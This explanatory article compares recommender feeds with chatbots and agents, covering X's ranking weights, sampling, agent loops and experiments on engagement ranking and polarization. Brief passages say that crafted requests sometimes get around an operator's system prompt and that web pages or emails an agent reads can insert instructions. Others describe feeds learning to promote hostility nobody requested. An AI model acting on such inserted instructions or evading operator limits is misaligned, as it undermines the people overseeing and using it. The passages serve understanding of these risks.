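# Curational and generative AI: which harms come from human control and which from systems acting on their own

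## What do "curational" and "generative" AI mean?

Curational AI selects, ranks, recommends or filters content that already exists. On Facebook, for example, people write posts and upload photographs, and a machine-learning model determines which of them each user sees first and which that user will probably never see. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound, video or code from a learned model. When someone asks ChatGPT why the sky is blue, the model writes a paragraph that very likely nobody has written word for word before.

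Most of the curational AI that people encounter daily is some form of recommender system, which predicts how a user will respond to each item and orders the items accordingly. This response is usually measurable engagement, such as clicks, replies, shares or time spent. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and social media feeds, takes from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan the question that most feeds are designed to answer: "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?" The paper calls this reasoning actuarial because an insurer also judges a customer by the records of similar customers, though it adds that the comparison to a human actuary is imperfect.

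A chatbot runs on a language model, a generative model that produces text one piece (a "token") at a time from learned probabilities. An AI agent is a generative model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line, so that it can carry out a series of actions with little or no human approval of each step. An agent that gets a date wrong may therefore buy a flight for the wrong day before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot would only state the wrong date.

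The operator is the company or person that runs a system and chooses its goals, settings and limits, as Meta does for the Facebook feed and OpenAI does for ChatGPT. The user reads the feed or prompts the model. One person can be both, for instance by running a downloadable model on a laptop.

"Generative AI" is an established term, but "curational AI" is not, and an engineer would more likely speak of recommendation, ranking, search or filtering. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) calls the traditional recommender "discriminative", roughly meaning that it scores the items it receives, and contrasts it with newer designs that can also edit items or create new ones. In the trade press, KMWorld's *The flip side of generative AI* uses "extractive AI" for a narrower class of system that answers with passages from existing documents and identifies their sources.

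"Generated" is also loosely defined. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of the rules on 27 social media platforms, found that many did not explicitly define AI-generated content and that the definitions it did find conflict. TikTok counts any image, video or audio that machine learning generated or modified. Pixiv, a site where artists share their work, counts only pieces made entirely or mostly by AI. A photograph with an AI-retouched sky would therefore count as AI-generated on TikTok but presumably not on Pixiv.

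### Where the contrast comes from

The pairing of curational and generative AI goes back to Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. In 2018 Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, founded the Center for Humane Technology with Raskin and Randima Fernando as a nonprofit that at first worked on social media. Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that in January 2023 he and Raskin both took calls from people inside AI laboratories. They turned what they heard into a slide presentation for heads of institutions and media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

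In their talk *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin described social media as humanity's first contact with AI and the new language models as its second. To help the audience remember, they called the first "curation AI" and the second "creation AI". They said curation AI was a fairly simple technology for calculating which photo or video would keep somebody scrolling, but that it was enough to cause information overload, addiction, polarization and a breakdown of democracy. They cited no studies for these effects at that point in the talk.

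Harris and Raskin argued that the second contact was new because the engineering had changed. In 2017 researchers introduced the Transformer, a design for neural networks that learn by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of a sequence. Images, sound and even brain scans could be treated as sequences, so fields that had been separate began to work on the same kind of model. Harris and Raskin nicknamed these models "GLLMMs", after the clay golem of Jewish folklore, because they showed abilities that their builders had not designed into them.

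The Center for Humane Technology (2023), which released the talk as a podcast episode on 24 March of that year, concluded that humanity lost its first encounter with AI, never repaired the business models behind it, and is about to repeat the mistake. The argument relies on continuity between the two kinds of AI as much as on contrast. A later version, which Belshaw quotes in *The death of consensus reality*, says explicitly that because nobody has fixed the misalignment of the first kind, people should expect all of its problems again with the second. In *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan found the talk valuable but was struck that the speakers discussed a race between companies without discussing the political economy of the technology sector.

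If anything, the examples in the talk suggest the opposite of the popular view that curational AI is a tool in human hands and generative AI acts by itself. Harris and Raskin said of the damage from feeds that "no one intended those things to happen": engineers were maximizing engagement, and people at YouTube did not know that better recommendations would lead viewers into "rabbit holes". In their examples of generative AI, a person directed the system. They described a caller who records three seconds of a child's voice, clones it, and phones the parents to ask for a social security number. They also showed a request to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to find a weakness in some email-server code and write a program to exploit it. They set aside the scenario of an AI improving itself beyond human control, which they called a real concern but not their subject that day.

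In a later interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris more bluntly called the AI behind social media "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue".

### Two questions inside one contrast

The terms "curational" and "generative" describe whether a system selects content or makes it. With either technology, a person may direct the result in some cases and not in others.

| | A person directed the result | Nobody asked for the result |
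|---|---|---|
| **The system selects existing content** | Staff at a platform boost posts that they have chosen | A ranking model learns to promote hostile posts because they draw replies |
| **The system makes new content** | A user orders a deepfake, a synthetic video or recording of a real person | A chatbot invents a fact |

Directed harm is harm that a person intended or knowingly used the system to cause. Unrequested behaviour is an output or action that no operator or user asked for or intended. Jim Rutt described an old but clear example of unrequested behaviour on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He had asked GPT-3.5 for the ten most prominent guests on the show he hosts, and about five of the people it named had never been on it. Rutt could plausibly have invited them, but a list that included them was no use to him.

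The rows of the table are fairly firm, but a case can move between columns. The ranking model's operator chose engagement as the goal and did not choose hostility, so the case belongs in the right-hand column. If staff then discover that the model is promoting hostility and leave the goal unchanged, the case moves at least some way to the left, even though the code is the same. The harm now continues with the operator's knowledge and earns the operator money. A company that sells a chatbot knowing that it invents names is in a similar position, though the invented names themselves earn it nothing.

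Requests also blur the line. Someone who asks for a picture of a street specifies perhaps a tenth of what appears in it and leaves the rest to the model, so it would be odd to say that the user directed all of the picture or none of it. The workable test is whether the user asked for the feature that does the harm. If a fake video humiliates a woman because it has her face in it, and the user asked for her face, the user directed the harm, even if the model chose the lighting and many other details. Rutt, by contrast, asked for a list of guests but not for the falsehood in it.

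With agents, the lower right-hand cell covers more kinds of events, because a system can now make a purchase or delete a file without being asked, as well as write a sentence. But a person can also instruct an agent to do harm, so an agent's involvement does not determine which cell an event belongs in.

### Different in degree or in kind?

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) makes the most systematic comparison. Ruth Appel, a communication researcher at Stanford who discloses two research projects with Meta, compared chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude with platforms such as Facebook and X on 21 features. She adapted some of them from Herbert Clark's 1996 list of features of face-to-face conversation.

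Twelve features are common to both. Both media learn from data, record what users do, adapt to each user over time and carry content on any subject. Both hide their workings behind a simple screen, and their decisions are opaque to users and often to experts. Both moderate content, leave users free to act and to express themselves, respond almost at once, recede from attention when not in use, and let the parties to an exchange be in different places. Appel found the other nine to differ:

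| Feature in Appel's comparison | Generative AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| The medium is itself the conversation partner | Yes | No |
| It connects users to other users | No | Yes |
| Use takes the form of a dialogue | Yes | No |
| It usually presents a single output | Yes | No |
| It serves content without end | No | Yes |
| It has many functions | Yes | No |
| Most moderation is invisible to the user | Yes | No |
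| Moderation comes before the user receives the content | Yes | No |
| The user can receive and produce content at the same time | No | Yes |

The two rows on moderation need some explanation. A platform typically removes a post after it has gone up, often because someone reported it, and users can see that something is missing. A chatbot company trains its model beforehand to avoid certain answers, and a user who gets a bland reply may not realize that the model is avoiding anything. Yet both lead to similar disputes. When Google's Gemini model produced images of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024, critics alleged anti-conservative bias, as others had with Facebook's ranking almost a decade earlier.

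Appel concluded that, for regulation, the differences are mostly "differences in degree, and not differences in kind", so lawmakers can reuse what they learned from social media. She asked which lessons about bias, transparency and user safety carry over, and she focused on content moderation. Her list doesn't cover whether the medium makes the content it shows or whether it takes actions in the world, so we can't use it to judge how much those two things matter. Her claim about regulation is also somewhat harder to apply in Europe, where AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* finds that chatbots that search the web don't fit neatly under either a law on user-generated content or a law on product safety.

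Some of the gaps she noted in 2024 have since narrowed. She wrote that social media companies relied on advertising while the prominent AI companies leaned towards subscriptions. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all put advertisements into AI products, and that OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test them in the free version of ChatGPT. She also noted that a chatbot stops once it has answered. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, observes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that chatbots now often keep people going by suggesting the next task. However, he sees one difference growing, which is that a feed infers what people want from their behaviour, while people tell a chatbot directly and share their secrets with it.

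The best-known statement of the opposite view is *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a *New York Times* essay published on the same day as the podcast episode. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote that social media had used a primitive AI "not to create content but to curate user-generated content". They argued that law, money, religion and art consist of language, so a machine that produces language is "seizing the master key to civilization". People have always seen the world through culture, they wrote, and "that cultural cocoon has hitherto been woven by other humans". On this view, a feed could distort human conversation only by using what humans had said. They offer little evidence that the change will be as large as they fear, but they do date one of their forecasts, that humans might no longer run the US presidential race by 2028.

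The Center for Humane Technology describes AI both as a new kind of product and as a continuation of social media. Its page *AI in Society* states that AI systems "are no longer simply tools we use" and have become participants in human relationships. Its page *The CHT Perspective* describes AI as following the "same dangerous playbook" as social media in pursuit of engagement. The two claims are compatible, since a new kind of product can serve the same incentive.

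Lev Manovich, a theorist of digital media, doubts that making and selecting feel very different in practice. In *from recommendations to generation tools without interfaces*, he says that when he describes a picture to an image generator, the tool "curates" for him a region of all the images it could produce and spares him most of the choices, much as a recommender does with his news. He bases this on his own experience as a user. Critics also commonly complain that generative AI only remixes what it learned from, which would make it a kind of curator. University of Cape Town's *Generative AI* (2026) answers that this complaint assumes a particular idea of creativity, one that looks doubtful given how culture has always worked. The complaint also seems too broad, since it would make curators of novelists, who recombine what they have read.

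*Σε ποιον ανήκει η δημόσια σφαίρα;* ("Who owns the public sphere?"), a 2026 article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, gives a more practical reason to think that generation changes something. A platform with only a recommender can predict what people will do, but it can only show them what others have posted. If nobody has made the video that would keep a particular viewer watching, a platform with a generative model can make it. This difference would hold even if every output were a remix and the model had no purposes of its own.

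Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, writes in *¿Quién le susurra al oído a tu chatbot?* ("Who is whispering in your chatbot's ear?") that feeds and search engines only selected content, whereas chatbots compose answers that look trustworthy. He calls this a move from curators to editors. He worries that a few companies control more and more of what people read, and he rejects the idea that machine autonomy is the problem. He counts five places where a company can steer a chatbot: the choice of training data, the feedback that rewards some answers over others, the web search that supplies sources, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and the safety filters that block some questions and answers.

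## How does each kind of system decide what people see?

Feeds and chatbots both rely on a model that estimates probabilities. They differ mainly in how the surrounding software uses those estimates. A feed sorts existing posts by them, while a chatbot uses them to pick one piece of text after another until the answer is complete.

### From candidates to a feed

A large platform holds too many posts to score them all each time someone opens the app, so its software first gathers a pool of perhaps a thousand candidates. Some come from accounts the viewer follows, and others from a fast, rough search for posts that resemble what the viewer has responded to before. Filters then remove posts the viewer has already seen, posts from accounts they have blocked, and posts that break the operator's rules, although some platforms do some of this filtering after ranking.

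A trained model then predicts how the viewer will respond to each remaining post. It gives no overall verdict on the post. Instead it gives a separate probability for each action that the operator has chosen to track, such as a like, a reply or a tap on "not interested". The operator's software multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

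As a formula, this is score(v, p) = Σ wₐ × P(a | v, p), where v is the viewer, p is the post and the sum runs over every tracked action a. Employees choose the weights wₐ, which are usually stored in an ordinary settings file. The model also contains millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts automatically and no employee picks. Engineers often call these parameters "weights" too, which confuses public discussion.

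Suppose a platform is choosing among three posts to show one viewer, and it counts only likes, replies and shares. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Probability of a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's baby photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| An insult aimed at a local politician | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| A guide to mending a bicycle tyre | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

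With weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and 10 for a share, the photo scores (1 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.02) + (10 × 0.002) = 0.42. The insult scores 0.37 and the guide 0.35. Now the operator changes the weight on replies and nothing else:

| Weight on replies | Photo | Insult | Guide | Order in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.31 | Photo, guide, insult |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Photo, insult, guide |
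| 10 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.40 | Insult, photo, guide |

The insult moves from last place to first, although the posts, the viewer and the model's predictions stay the same. Nobody at the platform wrote a rule in favour of insults, and the employee who raised the weight may have been thinking of replies as friendly conversation. A negative weight lowers a post's score. If the platform also tracks "not interested" with a weight of −20, and the model predicts a 1% chance of that response to the insult and none to the other two posts, the insult drops from 0.67 to 0.47 and the photo returns to first place.

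After computing the sum, most platforms reorder the list somewhat, for instance so that one prolific author doesn't fill the screen. The software then shows the feed and logs what the viewer does with it, including which posts the viewer scrolls past. These records become training data for the next version of the model.

The log covers only the posts that the system showed. If the model wrongly gives a post a low score, few people see it, so the company collects little evidence that the score was wrong. Viewers have a large but mostly indirect influence on what they see, through whom they follow and what they tap, and they can tap only on posts the system shows them.

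### X's published ranking code

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The first release, in spring 2023, closely followed the steps above. According to the company's description, quoted in Hootsuite's *Twitter reveals how its recommendation algorithm works*, the software pulled about 1,500 candidate tweets, and a neural network with about 48 million parameters, "continuously trained on Tweet interactions", produced ten probabilities for each. The company's public code repository, *the algorithm*, describes a similar arrangement for phone notifications. A light model cut down a huge pool, and a heavier one predicted whether the recipient would open and engage with what remained.

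That version heavily favoured conversation. PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media software, lists a weight of 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and 0.5 for a like. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the formula apparently ignored passive signals such as pausing over a tweet. It described this as a good thing, because people pause over trashy content that they would never repost. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from a research centre at New York University, pointed out that the release left out the model's parameters and other key details. Social Media Today adds that Elon Musk, X's owner, did not deliver the regular updates he had promised.

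In January 2026 X published a replacement. Its description, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, presents a single ranking model adapted from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released earlier. X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", according to a statement quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A hand-engineered feature is a clue that an engineer specifies in advance, such as whether a post has a photograph. Without such clues, the model has to learn what matters to people from their past likes, replies and shares, so some control passed from X's staff to the training process. It was hard to tell at first how much control the staff kept because, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* reported, X had withheld the ranking weights.

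Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like") that X released the weights, along with code for filtering posts, on 13 August 2026. The table compares PostEverywhere's list of the 2023 weights with the 2026 weights that Social Media Today took from an analysis by Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
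|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | Not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (for negative feedback generally) | −43 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, explains that the weights multiply the model's predictions for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. People often misread the weights as points per action, which would make one report cancel out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Suppose the model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The predicted like adds 0.025 and the predicted report subtracts 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel. The weight on reports has to be large because reports are so rare that a small weight would hardly ever affect the order. A campaign of coordinated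 reports would subtract nothing directly, though it might change the model's later predictions or trigger moderation.

According to the blog post, a typical request for the feed starts with a few thousand candidate posts. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, and the Phoenix model finds promising posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Phoenix then predicts about 60 things about each post, including how many seconds the viewer will spend looking at it. Each predicted second has a weight of only 0.004, but viewing time can still matter. By simple multiplication, a predicted 30 seconds adds 0.12 to the score, as much as a 24% chance of a like. X now counts some of the passive attention that the Knight Institute was glad to see left out in 2023.

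The software then adjusts the sum to produce a final score. It squeezes posts with a negative total into a narrow band just above zero, so that they rank below everything else. It can lift one little-seen post by a little-followed author to around position 15 or 16, which gives new material a chance and provides X with some of the evidence missing from its lopsided log. An author's first post keeps its full score, but the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from strangers lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from followed accounts. A last adjustment favours variety among the top posts. Staff at X chose all the numbers behind this process except the model's own predictions.

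The 50 best posts then go through a visibility check, and the viewer gets 35 of them. A viewer who follows an author overrides 26 of the operator's checks for that author's posts. X tunes its spam detectors to catch as much as possible, so they also catch some innocent posts. Those mistakes matter more when the viewer has asked to see the author than when the post comes from a stranger. Advertisers also have some influence. After the ranking, the code moves ordinary posts so that advertisements sit only beside compatible content. X had added the advertising module that does this by May, when it appeared in the updated description, *x algorithm*.

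X also made a real change like the one in the three-post exercise. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait" and that the company had known that angry replies were spreading such posts. In the message, which Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces, he said that X had therefore given the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts. The code seems to show a smaller change. According to the blog post, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is an original, which makes the weight four times as large for those posts and leaves the general weight unchanged. A friend's post with a 4% chance of a reply gains 0.6 points from this, while one with a 0.5% chance gains less than 0.1,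 so the change mainly raises friends' posts that people are likely to answer.

The weights keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracks each release with the help of the chatbot Claude, though nobody has confirmed his readings. Only the proportions between weights affect which sum is larger, so following a single weight from one release to the next can be misleading about whether a penalty grew or shrank. Mick found that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 around the end of November, while the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. It rose from about 2.2 to 2.8 relative to copying a link, which still had a weight of 20.

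Mick also describes a rule against posts that fish for replies. Grok, X's own language model, labels such posts, and the code can then ignore their predicted replies when it calculates the score. The public code lacks the final setting that turns the rule on, so he couldn't tell whether it was already active.

In *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, an expert argued that Musk no longer needs to instruct programmers to build his worldview into the algorithm, because the AI has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The weights were still secret when the institute published this comment, and the August release supports only half of the argument. The predictions do come from users' behaviour, and none of the published weights rewards anger as such. But the operator still sets about 60 weights and a series of multipliers by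 hand, and according to Bier, staff changed one of them because of its effect on the feed.

### From training text to an answer

A chatbot generates new text instead of sorting existing posts. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) defines a generative model as one that learns the distribution of a dataset and then samples new data that resemble the original. For text, this means learning which tokens tend to follow which. During training, the model receives the start of a passage, such as "The capital of France is", and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and a fair number of errors. The company chooses the training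 text, but its staff can read only a tiny fraction of it.

At this point the model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. If somebody types a question, it may well add four more, as if continuing an exam paper. Further training turns it into an assistant. People write sample answers for it to imitate. Then they compare pairs of its answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the company adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Some of the rating is automatic. A program can check whether code runs, and another language model can grade answers against written guidelines.

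Like a feed, this stage relies on a model that predicts human approval. A feed usually takes a viewer's click as approval, whereas a chatbot company mostly pays raters to judge whether an answer is good. The company writes the guidelines, but the raters apply them and the model extends their judgements to millions of questions no rater saw. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, the chatbot's answers may become more confident without anyone deciding that they should.

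When somebody uses a chatbot, the model receives the operator's system prompt, followed by the user's prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. It might give the chatbot a name, forbid legal advice and tell it to recommend the operator's own products. A company that builds its app on another firm's model writes the system prompt but has little say over the model's earlier training. The model processes the two prompts as one sequence of tokens. It is trained to prioritize the operator's instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that it will, so a cleverly worded request sometimes gets around them.

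The model then calculates probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one. Suppose the text so far is "A good pet for a small flat is a", and only three words are possible. A setting called the temperature determines how strongly the draw favours the likeliest word. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

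new probability of a token = p^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

The software squares the probabilities at a temperature of 0.5 and takes their square roots at a temperature of 2.

| Next word | The model's own probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| hamster | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| python | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and sees which word it falls on when the words are laid end to end, each with a length equal to its probability. A draw of 0.85 gives "hamster" at the lower temperature and "python" at the higher one. The software adds the word to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities for the next word. Once "python" is in the text, the model will probably go on to mention heat lamps and frozen mice. The user never asked for a snake, no employee chose one, and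 the model gave "python" the lowest probability of the three words.

The longer an answer is, the more likely it is to include an unusual choice of token. If each of 200 tokens had an independent 2% chance of being an unusual choice, about 98% of answers would contain at least one. Most of these would be harmless, such as "large" in place of "big". A low temperature makes answers more uniform but not necessarily truer, because the most likely token is false whenever the model has learned something false. Operators generally set the temperature in consumer chatbots, while programmers who use a model directly can often set it themselves.

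Many newer models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, using the same repeated draws, and the user may see only a summary of them. Most image generators use a different method called diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's description, until a picture is left. Because the starting noise is random, like the draws in text, the same description can yield many different pictures.

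The last step is an output filter, usually a smaller model that estimates how likely the text is to break the operator's rules. The operator picks the threshold above which the software blocks or replaces an answer. A stricter threshold stops more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones, the same trade-off that X faces with spam.

Chatbot companies log conversations too, and many use some of them in later training. But the model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn from a user's correction the way a continuously trained ranker learns from a click. It may seem to learn because the correction remains in the text the model reads before its next answer, and some chatbots save notes about a user for later conversations.

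### Adding tools and a loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. To turn it into an agent, the operator writes a program that runs some of that text as commands. The program gives the model a list of available tools and the format for requesting them. It carries out each request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or spending.

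Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dental appointment to next week. The model produces a request to search the user's calendar, and the program runs the search and returns the entries. The model then requests the dentist's booking page, finds two free times and submits the form for Tuesday at nine. The model chose the day and time, which the user had not specified.

Small error rates matter more in a loop than in a single answer. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right completes a 50-step job without a mistake about 60% of the time. This calculation leaves out a capable agent's ability to notice and correct errors. The loop also gives outsiders a way to try to insert instructions, because any web page or email the agent opens becomes part of the sequence the model reads, along with the instructions from the operator and the user.

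The operator decides which tools the agent has, how long it may run and which actions need a person's approval. The user sets the task and often grants access to accounts or files. Within those limits, the model picks the actions, often including ones that neither the operator nor the user had thought of. Much of an agent's value comes from that freedom, because listing every step could be as much work for the user as doing the job.

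### Who decides at each step

| Step | Operator | User | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feed:** gathering and filtering | Writes the rules and sets the size of the pool | Follows, mutes and blocks accounts | Finds posts that match past interests and flags likely spam |
| Predicting responses | Chooses which actions to predict | Supplies a history of behaviour | Calculates the probabilities |
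| Scoring and reordering | Sets the weights and multipliers | Usually has no say | Has little part |
| Logging and retraining | Chooses what to record and when to retrain | Responds to the posts on the screen | Picks up patterns that nobody specified |
| **Chatbot:** training on text | Chooses the text | May have written some of it | Learns which tokens follow which |
| Training on ratings | Writes the guidelines and picks the raters | Sometimes rates answers | Extends the ratings to new cases |
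| System prompt | Writes it | Usually can't see it | Interprets it |
| User's prompt | Limits its length and subject | Writes it | Interprets it |
| Sampling | Usually sets the temperature | Occasionally sets it | Supplies the probabilities, and chance does the rest |
| Output filter | Sets the threshold | Usually has no say | Estimates whether a rule is broken |
| **Agent:** tools and loop | Grants tools and sets limits | Sets the task and may approve steps | Picks each action |

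Among the systems in this list, chatbots give users more direct control than feeds do, because users can say what they want. Few feeds let users change the weights by typing a request for fewer insults or more posts about bicycle repair. But a feed's operator has more control than a chatbot's or an agent's operator over how the model's output takes effect. X's model produces probabilities, which affect the feed only through a formula that X's staff wrote. A chatbot's model produces the sentence that the user reads, and an agent's model produces the command that the program runs.

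This gives some support to the popular view that curational AI is under human control and generative AI acts on its own. But an operator can control the formula without controlling its results, as the invented insult shows.

### A stock of posts and an open set of outputs

Engineering no longer separates curational from generative AI well, because the same basic design can serve both purposes. Harris and Raskin traced the second contact with AI, the generative kind, to the Transformer, but X now ranks its feed with a Transformer adapted from a language model. A Transformer used for ranking takes in a viewer's history and a post and gives the chances of a like or a reply, while one used for writing takes in a text and gives the chances of each possible next token.

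Both kinds of system have a finite number of possible results, but far too many for anyone to inspect, so this number doesn't neatly separate them either. If X fills 35 places from 3,000 candidates, it can arrange more than 10¹²¹ different feeds. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 200 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish.

The two kinds of system differ in whether the items they show already exist. However many feeds X can arrange, it builds each one from the same few thousand posts, all of which existed before the model scored them. X's staff could in principle read all 3,000, delete one and know that it would appear in none of the feeds. A chatbot's answers don't exist until it generates them, so nobody can read them beforehand. The company can test the model on sample questions, train it away from bad answers and filter what comes out,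 but it can't go through the possible answers and remove the false ones. Nor can anyone go through all the possible pictures that, in Manovich's account, an image generator "curates" for its user.

A ranker can also compare complete items. It scores both the insult and the baby photo before showing either. A language model generates an answer one token at a time, normally without comparing whole answers, and it may be halfway through a sentence before the text becomes a false accusation. Some systems do generate several answers and use a second model to pick the best, which adds a small ranking step to a generator. Similarly, some recommenders can create new items as well as rank existing ones.

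The posts in a feed also have authors. If X recommends a false claim that a dentist is a fraud, some account posted it, and X can remove the post or the account, even if a bot runs it. If a chatbot invents the same claim in answer to a harmless question, no such account exists. The user asked about dentists, the operator told the model to be helpful, and the people whose writing was used to train it may never have heard of this dentist.

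## Which harms have been traced to systems that select content?

Every post in a feed has an author, so a ranking algorithm adds harm only by changing which posts people see. Researchers usually measure that change against a reverse-chronological feed, which lists the newest posts from the accounts a person follows and makes no predictions. Some have also switched people from one kind of feed to the other for weeks at a time to see whether their opinions change.

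### What engagement ranking promotes

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological feed for 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm had chosen for each person, and a separate request collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets, in random order, for the emotions the tweet's author expressed and the emotions they felt when reading it.

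The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the chronological tweets' ratings varied). If those ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet selected by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets. The selected tweets also expressed more hostility between political camps, by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger rose to 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt somewhat angrier after reading the algorithm's selection and thought a little worse of their political opponents, although they also felt slightly happier.

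To test whether the algorithm gives people what they want, Milli's team asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Participants liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mostly because people had rejected tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked their own. Attacks on their opponents were about as common as before. Asking users what they want would therefore probably make a feed calmer without making it much fairer to the other party.

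The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The researchers looked at only ten tweets per feed at one moment, and could not tell whether the change in people's feelings lasted. Milli and colleagues also note that the claim that YouTube leads people down "rabbit holes" has weakened, because later research found that people often reach extreme channels through outside links and their own subscriptions.

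Users' tastes matter for hateful posts too. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, ran an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in which random selection replaced the ranked feed. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but the platform also lost 35% of its total use. Exposure fell mainly because the people most interested in toxic posts spent less time on the app. Those people also engaged more with the toxic posts they still saw.

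Less drastic changes may have fewer drawbacks. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, around the 2024 presidential election. One of its three feeds gave lower priority to extremely frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic, and favoured constructive conversation. According to the university, this kind of feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform.

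None of these experiments found that anyone at a platform had asked for hostility, so it counts as unrequested behaviour, at least until staff knew about it. Staff at X knew by the time of Nikita Bier's message about ragebait in August 2026.

### Whether ranking changes political attitudes

It is harder to show that a feed changes what people believe. The largest attempt was a set of experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) summarizes one in which researchers moved a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party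 did not detectably change. Related experiments that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts also found no detectable change in attitudes. Garcia concluded in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (2023) that the results show the limits of trying to reduce polarization by altering the feed.

An experiment on X has since complicated that conclusion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to spend about seven weeks in summer 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Some of the 4,965 people who finished had to switch feeds, in one direction or the other, and the rest kept the feed they already used. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from that of turning it off, which was not possible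 in the Meta experiment.

Turning on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, about 20% of those who stayed on it considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched. Those who switched were also more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This effect is small for one person but could matter in a close election if it held across a large electorate. Turning the algorithm off changed none of these opinions, even though the group that started on the algorithmic feed was about three times as large, which made a change easier to detect.

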